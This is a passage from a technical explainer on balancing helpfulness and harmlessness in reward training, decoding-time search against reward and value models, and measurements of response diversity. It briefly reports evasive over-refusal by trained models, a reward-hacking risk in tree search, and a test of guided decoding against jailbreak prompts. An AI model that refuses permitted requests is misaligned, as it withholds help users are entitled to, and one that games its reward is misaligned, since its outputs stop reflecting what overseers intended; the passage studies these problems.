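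In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a language model chose the better one according to a principle. The researchers mixed these choices with human comparisons for helpfulness and trained a single reward model on both, as in the earlier work. But the harmlessness data now favoured an explanation over a flat refusal.

Crowdworkers found the resulting policies less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than policies trained on human labels for both goals. But the researchers had also changed the test by telling these workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The workers who supplied the original training data had often rewarded evasion. The result shows that a written instruction can correct evasiveness, but it is weaker evidence that labels from a model are better than labels from people given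 the same instruction.

### Current practice

These methods are now historical, but developers still use parts of them. *DeepSeek-R1* used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek assigned each general prompt to a helpfulness set or a safety set, and the matching model supplied the reward. This resembles Meta's rule without the threshold, so a harmful answer to a prompt in the helpfulness set would receive no separate safety penalty. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, similar to that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and relied on an external risk control system to improve it.

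OpenAI moved away from training models mainly to decide when to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with this approach using a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse harmful requests, fully answered a neutrally worded version but refused a more suspicious-sounding version of the same request. Its response depended on the user's apparent intent, although the danger came from the information in the answer.

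*Safe-completion training* scores the answer instead. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one model scores safety from 0 to 1 against a written policy, another scores helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

A response can count as helpful either by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives and a clear explanation. For the wifi request, instructions with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0 score 0 overall. A flat refusal with a helpfulness of 0.1 and a safety of 1 scores 0.1, and the explanation, with 0.6 and 1, scores 0.6. A seriously unsafe answer therefore scores low however helpful it is, and so does a safe but useless one.

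Yuan and colleagues trained one model with refusals and an otherwise matching model with safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged responses to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour and could rate two responses as equally helpful.

| Model | Safety training | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
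| Matched pair | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Matched pair | Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusals | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completions | 90% | 56% |

The matched pair gives better evidence about the method, since GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. On a wider set of about 9,000 prompts, with answers graded by a model, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. Its helpfulness score on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, partly because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice or alternatives a higher one. The model became slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit acts, though its unsafe answers were generally less severe.

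Several 2026 methods also reward the two goals separately. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives 0.5 points for a safe response to a sensitive but acceptable prompt and another point for answering it, so an unnecessary refusal earns only a third of the available reward. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a reward model that gives graded scores based on a written safety policy, so developers can change the rules without collecting new labels. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) combines policies instead of adding their rewards. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost during decoding.

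In its constitution for Claude (2026), Anthropic writes that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe" and that the risks of too much caution are as real as those of harm. Anthropic still uses reinforcement learning to train for harmlessness. It has also found that training on documents about the constitution, or on stories about AIs behaving admirably, improves alignment, and that these improvements last through later reinforcement learning.

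### Is the conflict inherent?

One view is that better data can remove most of the conflict. Much of the evasiveness in 2022 arose because workers rewarded it and the comparisons contained few good answers to harmful requests. Asking a single question about overall quality also seems to confuse people. Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when judging each separately, but only 61.7% when giving one overall preference. Large reward models perform well on both goals, and both Safe RLHF and safe-completion training made models more helpful without making them less safe overall.

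The opposing view is that the goals themselves conflict. Bai and colleagues wrote that harmlessness often acts as a constraint on helpfulness, and they found no similar conflict when they added summarization. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same conflict in models that carry out tasks with tools. The models were trained with DPO for safety, helpfulness or both, in various orders. Gains in one tended to accompany losses in the other, and a straight line explained 77% of the variation. Training for both goals at once did not produce strategies that were good at both. The paper leaves open whether the cause is the goals, the training method or too little data.

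The gains in both helpfulness and harmlessness show that the earlier model was worse than it needed to be, but they don't show that every trade-off is gone. A flat refusal to discuss someone's bad mood helps nobody, so replacing it doesn't make the model less safe. The pyrotechnics question does involve a trade-off, because the details that would help a licensed display technician would also help someone building a bomb. GPT-5 withheld the figures and suggested published standards and the manufacturer's data, which is safer than o3's full answer but less useful to the technician. Better comparisons can teach a policy to give the most useful answer its developer permits, but the developer still has to decide how much detail to permit.

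## Decoding experiments: searching for a higher-reward response

A developer can raise the reward of an assistant's responses without further training. The policy generates several responses, or several continuations of an unfinished one, and the developer keeps the one that a reward model or value model scores highest. Unlike training, which takes a large amount of computation once, this search adds computation to every response.

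### Best-of-n on the 2022 assistant

Bai and colleagues tested best-of-n with their 52-billion-parameter context-distilled model. They generated 1, 4, 16 or 64 responses to each prompt and kept the one scored highest by a reward model of the same size, trained only on helpfulness comparisons. The context-distilled model's Elo score for helpfulness, fitted to crowdworkers' choices, rose with every increase in n.

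The chat window normally displayed a reply while the model was still writing it. With best-of-n, no reply can appear until the model has finished every candidate and the reward model has scored them. When only one of two competing models used best-of-n, the researchers withheld both replies until both were complete, so that workers would not favour the faster model.

Each fourfold increase in n takes more computation than the last and raises the best score by less. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 4 responses is on average 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.8 above, and the best of 64 is 2.3 above. Going from 16 samples to 64 quadruples the computation and raises the average best score by a little over half a standard deviation.

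The rough finding that the online-trained policy did at least as well with a single response as best-of-64 is based on these tests. They came from an earlier stage of the project with different data and settings, so the scores are not directly comparable. If the finding holds, reinforcement learning gave users roughly what they would otherwise have got from choosing the best of 64 attempts at every reply. The researchers also found that reward grew with divergence in their training runs much as it does under best-of-n, so reinforcement learning and best-of-n may change a policy's responses in similar ways.

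The experiment covered helpfulness only, so it doesn't show whether search would make harmful replies rarer. It also stopped at 64 samples, so we don't know at what point over-optimisation would have begun.

### Scoring an unfinished response

Best-of-n wastes compute on finishing responses that go wrong in the first sentence. A search that scores partial responses could abandon them early, but an ordinary reward model may not score partial responses reliably. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on complete responses may give any score to an incomplete one. For example, a model could give every unfinished response a zero and score it properly only at the last token. It would fit the training comparisons perfectly but give a search no guidance until the response was nearly over. Real reward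 models are probably not that bad, but training only on complete responses doesn't rule it out.

PPO already produces a network for this job, the value model, which is trained on responses from the same policy that will finish the text. Developers usually discard it after training. Liu and colleagues kept it and combined it with Monte Carlo tree search, a method AlphaGo used to play Go, in a system they call PPO-MCTS.

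### How PPO-MCTS chooses a token

Before writing each token, the algorithm builds a tree of possible continuations. The root is the prompt plus the response so far, and each branch adds one token. The algorithm records how often it has visited each piece of text and the average value it has found there. It builds the tree by repeating four steps, and one round of the four is a *simulation*:

1. **Select.** Starting from the root, the algorithm follows the branch with the highest selection score, then the best branch after that, until it reaches text that it has not yet evaluated.
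2. **Expand.** The policy calculates probabilities for the next token, and the algorithm adds the k most likely tokens as new branches.
3. **Evaluate.** The value model predicts the final reward from this text. The algorithm doesn't write the rest of the response to check, because that would be slow. If the response is already complete, the reward model scores it instead.
4. **Back up.** The algorithm carries the prediction back along the path to the root and updates the visit counts and average values on the way.

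The selection score for adding token a to text s is

Q(s, a) + c × p(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the current estimate of the token's value, p is the probability the policy gives it, N(s) is the number of visits to the text before it, and N(s, a) is the number of visits to the text with the token added. The constant c controls how strongly the search favours rarely tried tokens. The second term is large for a token with a high p and shrinks as visits to that token increase.

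Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited the current text four times. Token A has a probability of 0.7, three visits and a Q of 10, so its selection score is 10 + 0.7 × 2 / 4, or 10.35. Token B has a probability of 0.3 and no visits, so its score is 0.3 × 2 / 1, or 0.6, plus whatever Q is used for an untried token.

Tree search usually gives an untried branch a starting value of zero. Token B would then score 0.6, and the search would keep returning to A even if B led to a better response. Values from PPO can be in the tens, so the second term is rarely large enough to close the gap. Liu and colleagues found that the search could end up always following the policy's first choice. They therefore start each new token at the value of the text before it. If that value is 10.5, B scores 11.1 and the search tries it next.

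Suppose the value model then rates the text with B at 9.8, slightly worse than the text with A. With five visits to the parent text, B's score drops to 10.14 and A's becomes 10.39, so the next simulation goes back to A after only one visit to B.

After the last simulation, the algorithm picks a token according to the visit counts:

probability of choosing a ∝ N(s, a)^(1/τ)

If A has 14 visits and B has 6, a temperature τ of 1 gives A a 70% chance of being chosen. As τ approaches 0, that chance approaches 100%. The algorithm then adds the chosen token to the response and searches for the next one, reusing the part of the tree below the chosen token.

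### The test on helpful and harmless dialogue

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the chatbot they had trained from LLaMA-7B, using prompts from both halves of HH-RLHF. For each token, the search ran 20 simulations with 20 branches at every expansion, then selected the most-visited token. Responses were limited to 256 tokens. The table gives the reward model's average score for these responses.

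| Decoding method | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Sampling from the PPO policy | 1.718 |
| PPO-MCTS | 1.753 |
| PPO-MCTS with the reward model in place of the value model | 1.700 |
| Stepwise value sampling | 0.895 |

Swapping in the reward model made the search slightly worse than no search, as one might expect if that model scores unfinished text inaccurately. Stepwise value sampling takes the policy's most likely tokens, scores each with the value model and samples according to those scores, without a tree or any lookahead. The policy's probabilities affect only which tokens make the shortlist. The poor result shows that good scores for single tokens aren't enough when the decoder largely ignores those probabilities.

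People also preferred the responses from PPO-MCTS, which had a win rate 5 percentage points higher than the policy's. This lead is larger than expected from a reward gain of 0.036 points, at which people should choose the searched response about 50.9% of the time, a lead of less than 2 points. Without ties, a 5-point lead would correspond to a gain of 0.10.

Search may have improved the responses in ways the reward model did not capture, but chance is at least as good an explanation. Telling a 5-point lead from an even split with 95% confidence takes about 1,500 comparisons, assuming one judgement per pair and no ties. The paper gives no sample size for the dialogue test. Its human test on toxic text used 200 pairs of responses with three judges each.

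The baseline also differed from PPO-MCTS in choosing its tokens at random. It used nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the most likely ones, up to a combined probability of 90%. PPO-MCTS made no random choices, so part of the small gain could come from removing randomness. The test did not include a plain policy that always took its most likely token.

### What the missing KL term risks

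In the full algorithm, the value of a token includes the same penalty as in PPO training:

Q(s, a) = −λ log[policy(a) / reference(a)] + γ × average value of the text with a added

A completed response also gets its final reward. The researchers could not use this formula for the dialogue chatbot because reward whitening and the adaptive KL coefficient had left the penalty and the value model's predictions on different scales, so they dropped the first term and used only the average value.

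Liu and colleagues warn that this makes reward hacking more likely, because the search can choose a token that the policy rates as likely and the reference model rates as improbable, without a penalty. The search is still partly restrained, since it considers only the policy's 20 most likely tokens and the value model learned to predict returns that already included later penalties. In this test, human preference moved in the same direction as the reward, but a gain of 0.036 points is too small to test the reward model much. A longer search with a weaker value model could give a different result.

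### Best-of-n and longer training on sentiment steering

Liu and colleagues compared PPO-MCTS with best-of-n and with longer PPO training on their sentiment task, not on dialogue. In this task, GPT-2 Large continues negative text in a positive tone for up to 20 tokens. PPO-MCTS used 50 simulations per token, and best-of-n used 50 samples. Lower perplexity again suggests more fluent text.

| Method | Positive continuations | Perplexity |
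|---|---|---|
| PPO policy, one sample | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Best-of-50, chosen by the value model | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| Best-of-50, chosen by the reward model | 72.2% | 3.58 |
| Stepwise value sampling | 62.5% | 4.94 |
| PPO-MCTS with the reward model | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| PPO-MCTS | 86.7% | 3.42 |
| PPO with four times as many extra steps | 75.5% | 3.87 |
| PPO with nine times as many extra steps | 86.3% | 4.12 |
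| PPO with four times as many extra steps, plus MCTS | 96.2% | 3.72 |

The paper's main comparison is with best-of-50 chosen by the value model, which did no better than a single sample. This is a weak baseline because PPO trains the value model on unfinished text, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that its output for a finished response need not match the reward. When the reward model chooses instead, as in ordinary best-of-n, the lead of PPO-MCTS shrinks from 35 points to a still clear 15. On a toxicity-reduction task, best-of-n, again with the value model choosing, lowered the average worst-case toxicity by 5%, compared with 34% for PPO-MCTS.

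Longer PPO training nearly matched the search. It made the text less fluent, but it adds no computation to each response, so for a heavily used assistant it could easily require less computation overall. Combining the two, by running the search on the longer-trained policy, gave the highest share of positive text in the table.

More simulations also raised the share of positive text, from 73% with 5 simulations to 79% with 10, 83% with 20 and 87% with 50, but perplexity rose as well. With one simulation and one branch, the share was 64%. In that setting the algorithm can only choose the policy's most probable token, so it does no real search. Removing randomness alone had therefore raised the share by 12 points, about a third of the whole gain over sampling. This makes it more plausible that some of the gain on dialogue also came from removing randomness.

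Success also depended on the better initialisation, falling from 87% to 79% when untried tokens started at zero. Doubling c barely helped, and doubling it again lowered success to 74%.

Sentiment is easier to optimize than helpfulness because a single word can determine it and the continuations are short. The 34-point gain on sentiment is therefore a poor guide to the gain to expect in dialogue, where the same method added 0.036 points of reward.

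### Guiding each token with a reward model

Other decoders do without a tree. In Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, the reward model scores each of the policy's k most likely next tokens, and the decoder takes the token with the highest

log policy(token) + w × r(text with the token added)

Suppose the assistant has written "A flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs" and the policy gives "exactly" a probability of 50% and "roughly" 20%. Their log probabilities are −0.69 and −1.61. If the reward model scores the text 0.2 with "exactly" and 1.2 with "roughly", adding 1.5 times the reward to each log probability gives totals of −0.39 and 0.19, so the decoder writes "roughly". With a weight of 0.5 instead of 1.5, it would write "exactly".

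Khanov and colleagues used a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF with k = 10 and w = 1.5. Average reward was about 20% higher than with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. The same reward model guided the search and scored the result, so an increase was to be expected. Raising the weight w further eventually lowered even this reward. The researchers suspect that a high weight favours tokens that score well immediately but lead to a worse response later.

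GPT-4 also compared responses to 300 prompts and rated ARGS as better than or equal to greedy decoding 64% of the time. Against two common kinds of random sampling, the figures were 54% and 55%. These figures count ties as successes, so random sampling won outright in about 45% of cases. Greedy decoding may have done worse partly because it repeats itself. In one printed example, a user asked how to set up a Christmas light show, and greedy decoding produced the same question about strings of lights three times, while ARGS suggested types of light, power strips and a test run. Random sampling can also break such loops, without a reward model.

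Rashid and colleagues tried to fix the mismatch between complete and partial responses in a version they call PARGS. They cut both responses in each comparison to the same length and trained the reward model to prefer the beginning of the preferred response. In the flight question, both responses might begin the same way, which would make the label for those words arbitrary. With enough data, though, the score should reflect how likely a beginning is to lead to a preferred response.

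They tested it on HH-RLHF with Llama-2-7B and a reward model about a twentieth of that size. A separate reward model, trained on complete responses, graded 100 outputs from each method:

| Method | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 0.17 |
| DPO | −0.79 |
| PARGS | −0.88 |
| Other methods with an unchanged policy | −1.42 to −0.97 |

PARGS was the best of the methods that leave the policy unchanged and generate only one response, although its lead over ARGS was within the margin of error. Best-of-10 beat every other method by about a full point, by far the largest gap in the table. GPT-4's evaluations agreed with the ranking, with best-of-10 beating PARGS in 53% of comparisons, losing in 36% and tying in the rest. DPO beat PARGS in 59% of GPT-4's comparisons.

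### Choosing a block at a time

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained a value model separately from PPO. The original policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the value model learns to predict the final score from every point along the way. It can then guide decoding in two ways. Token by token, the decoder samples from

policy(token) × exp(λ × value of the text with the token added)

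after rescaling the results to add up to 1. Here a higher λ means more weight on the value, the reverse of its role in the KL penalty. The formula resembles the ideal policy in the section on mathematical results, but it applies to one token at a time. The exact token-by-token version of that ideal policy would require a sum over every possible ending, which is far too many to calculate.

In *blockwise* decoding, the policy generates K alternative continuations of M tokens each, the value model selects one, and the process repeats. If M covers the whole response, this becomes best-of-n with the value model selecting the response.

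Blockwise decoding can move a long way from the policy with few samples, because it makes a new choice at every block. Mudgal and colleagues give an upper bound on the divergence of

(log K − (K − 1)/K) × number of blocks

With K = 4 and a response of 128 tokens in blocks of 32, the bound is 0.64 × 4, or about 2.5 nats. Best-of-n reaches the same bound at n = 34. When the researchers used response length as the reward, blockwise decoding with K = 6 did about as well as best-of-50.

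The results on helpful and harmless dialogue were weaker. A larger language model, PaLM 2-L, compared the responses with those of the unguided policy. Guiding every token improved the responses little. Blockwise decoding improved them substantially, but did not match best-of-n at the same divergence. Larger blocks worked better, up to the largest size tested, 32 tokens.

The value models had learned the human preferences poorly. On 1,500 test comparisons from HH-RLHF, the reward model chose the preferred response 71% of the time and the value models 63%, even though the value models were scoring complete responses. Mudgal and colleagues attribute this to noise in the training data. Length is also much easier to predict from half a response than helpfulness is, which would explain why the method did so well on the first task and not on the second.

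Searching for helpfulness and harmlessness also made responses longer. When the researchers added a penalty to keep the length unchanged, the win rate fell. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from a bias in PaLM 2-L toward longer answers, but the experiment can't rule out that the added length was useful.

The value model also worked with a larger policy that had not been used to train it, and did about as well as best-of-n. When the researchers combined it with a DPO-trained policy, K = 8 gave roughly the same win rate and divergence as K = 32 with the original policy, so training had again replaced some of the search. With the DPO policy and K = 4, blockwise decoding and best-of-n did equally well.

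### Successors in 2025 and 2026

A value model trained on ordinary responses has seen few excellent ones, so it may be a poor guide once the search starts finding them. A similar problem led Bai and colleagues to collect fresh comparisons every week. In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from the PPO-MCTS one, address it by retraining the value model on the search's own output. They sample four responses to each prompt, train the value model on the responses' scores, use it to guide the next round of sampling, and train it again.

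The search keeps B partial responses at a time. The policy generates B continuations of each, the value model scores all B², and the search keeps the best B. The experiments used HH-RLHF, with Llama-3-8B as the policy and 1-billion-parameter reward and value models. With the same search procedure, mean reward was 2.1 when a plain reward model scored the continuations, as in ARGS, and about 2.7 with value models trained only on the original policy's responses. Sampling four responses per prompt raised it to 2.8, and the second round of training raised it to 3.1. A third round added only 0.05.

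GPT-4 preferred the final system to the original policy 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for DPO and 64.9% for a value model trained in the style of controlled decoding. The test used 300 prompts, so the lead over DPO could be partly luck. Liu, Li and colleagues also report that their method needs half the computation of DPO, but this counts only training, and their search requires extra computation for every response, which DPO does not. They did not compare their method with best-of-n, which beat guided decoding on dialogue in both earlier studies that tested it with a standard reward model.

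They also tested the search against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For a version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed, the share of safe responses rose from 65% to between 81% and 86%, depending on the value model. For the standard version, it rose from 93% to between 96% and 97%. The value models were trained on 4,800 attacks from the same collection as the 200 test prompts, so new kinds of attack might get through more often.

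Newer methods try to concentrate the search where it helps most. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) does this, whereas its blockwise baseline uses the same number of samples throughout. When searching for helpful and harmless text, it scores partial responses with a reward model of only 0.3 billion parameters. Scoring therefore takes little compute, but the method depends on a general-purpose reward model judging unfinished text correctly. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes other methods that intervene only where the language model is uncertain about the next token.

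The same paper points out that no method that chooses among samples can return a good response unless the policy generates one. It proposes using both the reward model's score and its gradients, which indicate how to change a response to raise that score. This might reach responses that sampling would miss, though it might also find the reward model's errors faster.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* changes the score used in the search rather than the search method. It sets the balance between reward and a penalty for harm, then passes the combined score to any of these decoders. A developer could therefore change the balance without retraining the policy.

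### What the search costs

The main decoders differ in what they score, when they score it and how much work they add.

| Method | What scores the candidates | When | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Reward model | After complete responses | n responses for each one shown |
| ARGS | Reward model trained on complete responses | At every token | 1.9 times the time of greedy decoding, with a 2.7-billion-parameter policy and k = 10 |
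| PARGS | Reward model trained on partial responses | At every token | 47% more computation, with a 7-billion-parameter policy and k = 10 |
| Controlled decoding, by token | Separately trained value model | At every token | One call to the value model per token |
| Controlled decoding, by block | Separately trained value model | After each block | K versions of every block |
| PPO-MCTS | Value model from PPO | During S simulations before every token | Up to about 2S times ordinary decoding |
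| Evolutionary guided decoding | Value model retrained on guided responses | After each block | B² versions of every block |

PARGS adds little computation when its reward model is much smaller than the policy. Ten evaluations by a network a twentieth of the policy's size take about half as much computation as one step of the policy. With GPT-2 Large as the policy, the same reward model was much larger relative to the policy, and it added 4.3 times the policy's own computation. Best-of-10 always adds nine times the policy's computation. PARGS with the 7-billion-parameter policy therefore uses less computation than even best-of-2, and it used less than best-of-10 in the tests where best-of-10 beat it.

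PPO-MCTS, at the other extreme, runs both the policy and the value model in each simulation. The two models were the same size in the dialogue test, so using 20 simulations per token takes about 40 times as much computation as ordinary decoding. A 256-token reply takes up to 5,120 simulations. Reusing parts of the tree saves some computation, but storing earlier calculations in memory doesn't change the ratio, because ordinary decoding benefits equally. With roughly the same computation, a developer could generate 40 complete responses and use the reward model to select the best one. Nobody has reported that comparison for the dialogue chatbot, so it is unclear whether the tree search justifies its extra computation there.

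Waiting time matters as well as computation. Best-of-n can generate its candidates in parallel, but the user sees nothing until the last one finishes. Tree search is hard to parallelize because each simulation depends on the results of the one before. Blockwise decoding is better suited to chat because it can show the first 32 tokens as soon as it has used the value model to choose them, for about the same total computation as best-of-n with the same number of samples.

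### Use in deployed assistants

These studies all tested research models and provide no evidence that a deployed assistant uses PPO-MCTS or a similar search against a reward model. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most researchers and engineers deployed only the policy and decoded with simple methods, and that the value model was often not saved or released. Companies could have adopted such a search since then without announcing it.

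Changes in training have also made value models less readily available. The open recipes for Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-R1 rely on DPO and group relative policy optimisation, neither of which produces a value model. To search with one after such training, a developer would have to train it separately, as in controlled decoding.

The policy could also be trained to imitate the choices of the tree search, so that the search would not have to run for every reply. AlphaGo's successors were trained this way. Liu and colleagues suggest doing the same for language models but foresee two difficulties. Building the trees is slower than sampling responses for PPO, and a language model has so many possible tokens that the visit counts may be spread too thinly to be of much use for training.

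## Measurements of response diversity after training and after search

Training and search both favour some responses over others, so they can make answers less varied. The measured loss of variety depends on the metric, because responses can come to vary more in wording but less in meaning.

### Counting words and counting ideas

Suppose a user asks three times for a pet that suits a small flat. One assistant offers three ideas ("Get a cat", "Get a fish" and "Get a snail"), while another words one idea in three ways ("Get a cat", "Try owning cats" and "Felines suit flats").

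*Distinct-n* is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of responses, divided by the total number of such sequences. Each three-word answer contains two pairs of neighbouring words, so each assistant produces six pairs. The first assistant uses "get a" three times, which leaves four different pairs and a distinct-2 of 4/6, or 0.67. The second assistant never repeats a pair, so it gets a higher score of 1 even though its answers all express one idea.

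*Embedding distance* is an attempt to measure how much responses differ in meaning. A separate network converts each response into a list of numbers, called a vector, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The distance between two responses is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. This distance is then averaged over all pairs of responses.

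The *Vendi score* converts the same similarities into an effective number of different responses. It is 1 if all the responses are identical, and equals the number of responses if they have nothing in common. The formula is

effective number = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, divided by the number of responses. If every pair of answers from the first assistant has a similarity of 0.4, and every pair from the second has 0.9, the three measures give these results:

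| | Cat, fish and snail | Three ways of suggesting a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Embedding distance | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Effective number | 2.6 | 1.3 |

All of these measures compare several responses to one prompt. Researchers can also compare one response to each of many prompts. An assistant that always recommends a cat to people who want a pet and baking to people who want a hobby has no variety within a prompt but some across prompts. Another assistant might suggest many pets and many hobbies but open every reply with the same compliment and close it with the same offer of help, which would lower its variety across prompts.

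### Early evidence

Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that reinforcement learning lowered the entropy of their policies, concentrating probability on fewer responses. On the gender test, the trained policies resembled an untuned model sampled at a temperature of about 0.6, which is another sign of narrowing.

In their programming test, however, the largest trained model solved more problems than the original model at every number of attempts, up to 100. A varied model has an advantage when it gets many attempts at a problem, because a repetitive one keeps making the same mistake. If training had only made the policy more repetitive, the original model should have caught up as the number of attempts grew. The trained model's greater reliability evidently outweighed any loss of variety over that range.

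Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared supervised fine-tuning, best-of-n and PPO in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. According to Skobelev, Fithian and Han's summary of the results in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), PPO reduced variety both within and across prompts in text summarisation, but made no meaningful difference in general instruction following. PPO changes the model itself, whereas a developer who uses best-of-n can restore the earlier variety by switching off the selection.

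### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, on 15 tasks ranging from mathematics to fiction. They removed any written reasoning before comparing the answers. The table shows the share of the pretrained model's embedding distance that remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks.

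| | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | – | – | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the Think model's semantic variety, and DPO removed only a little more. In the Instruct model, fine-tuning removed 38% and DPO another 23%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the fine-tuning data, which came from a wider range of sources for Instruct than for Think.

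Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, so its own fine-tuning raised the share from 38% to 62%. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore widen a model's range as well as narrow it. The comparison can't show that the number of sources caused the change, because the new examples also lacked written reasoning and included new kinds of task. The two models still ended at nearly the same level.

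On average, reinforcement learning changed the variety of Think's and Instruct's responses only slightly, and in opposite directions. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the pretrained model's. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept most of their variety, but many of their responses improved little. On creative writing, a judging model preferred their stories to the pretrained model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% of the time for Think and Instruct.

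The final models also show that diversity of wording can differ from diversity of meaning. The wording score here is a version of distinct-n, averaged over sequences of one to five tokens and adjusted for length.

| | Pretrained model | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Creative writing** | | | |
| Wording | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Embedding distance | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Effective number, out of 16 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
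| **Contested topics** | | | |
| Wording | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Embedding distance | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Effective number, out of 16 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

After training, sixteen stories used a wider range of phrases but amounted to fewer than three different stories. Some of the rise in the wording score probably comes from the pretrained model repeating itself, as language models often do at low temperatures. The pretrained model's wording score on creative writing was 0.36 at a temperature of 1.0 and 0.23 at 0.6.

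Embedding distance can also miss disagreement, because two answers that take opposite sides on a question can use the same vocabulary and have similar embeddings. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also used a classifier that predicts whether one text implies or contradicts another. On the contested topics, Think's answers still contradicted each other slightly more often than they agreed, while Instruct's leaned slightly towards agreement. The classifier can't distinguish a fair range of opinions from mere inconsistency.

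### Variety among good answers

A pretrained model may look varied because it makes many different mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues remeasured variety among correct responses only. On GSM8K, the average distance between all responses fell from 0.172 in the pretrained model to 0.051 in Think. Among correct responses it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, so most of the narrowing remained when incorrect responses were excluded.

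The researchers estimate that narrowing among correct responses accounts for 83% of the lost diversity on a test of precise instructions but less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, where most of the pretrained model's variety came from programs that did not work. The nine remaining tasks had no filter for correctness, so some of the lost diversity on stories and contested topics may also come from the model giving fewer poor or irrelevant answers.

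The loss of variety makes repeated sampling less useful. When the pretrained model answers each GSM8K problem 16 times and submits its most common answer, its accuracy rises from 56% to 80%. The same procedure adds only 0.4 points for Think, which is already right 93% of the time and mostly repeats itself.

On another set of Python problems, called MBPP, the trained models' lead shrank as attempts increased:

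| | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 23.9% | 54.0% |
| Instruct | 37.8% | 53.2% |
| Think | 44.1% | 58.0% |

Given sixteen attempts, the pretrained model caught up with Instruct but not with Think. Bai and colleagues' finding that training helped at every number of attempts therefore doesn't hold for every model and test.

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) found that preference-tuned models (those trained with DPO or reinforcement learning) produced more diversity than models with only supervised fine-tuning. This seems to contradict the Olmo 3 results, but Shypula, Li and colleagues counted only variety among outputs that met a standard of quality.

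The researchers wrote 108 open-ended programming prompts that specified the form of the input but not what the program should do. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a value, and two programs counted as the same if they always returned the same results. This let the researchers compare what the programs did without using another language model as a judge.

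Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models produced more duplicates among their valid programs, but wrote so many more valid programs that their total variety was higher. As a hypothetical example, if one model writes 8 valid programs out of 32, all different, and another writes 28 valid programs, of which only 14 are different, the second still gives a user 6 more different programs to choose from.

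Models trained with reinforcement learning scored 2.5 standard deviations above fine-tuned ones on this measure, while the gain from DPO was 0.4 standard deviations and could have been due to chance. On 100 creative writing prompts, both kinds of preference tuning reduced variety, but increased it when the researchers weighted variety by quality. These results depend on GPT-4.1 mini's ratings of the stories' quality and similarity.

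One version of the programming score also overstates variety, because it counts a working program and a broken one as two different valid outputs. If half of the 32 programs crashed and the other half all did the same thing, 52% of the pairs would count as different. The score could therefore rise when a larger share of programs work, even if they contain no new ideas.

The two sets of results agree more than their headlines suggest, because in both, training narrowed the range of good answers but made good answers much more common. The trained model may be better for a programmer who wants many usable ideas, but its reliable fluency doesn't make up for missing opinions when someone wants to hear several sides of a political question.

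### Comparing models with people

A fall in variety doesn't show that a model has too little of it. Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people by using the chance that two independent answers to a question are the same:

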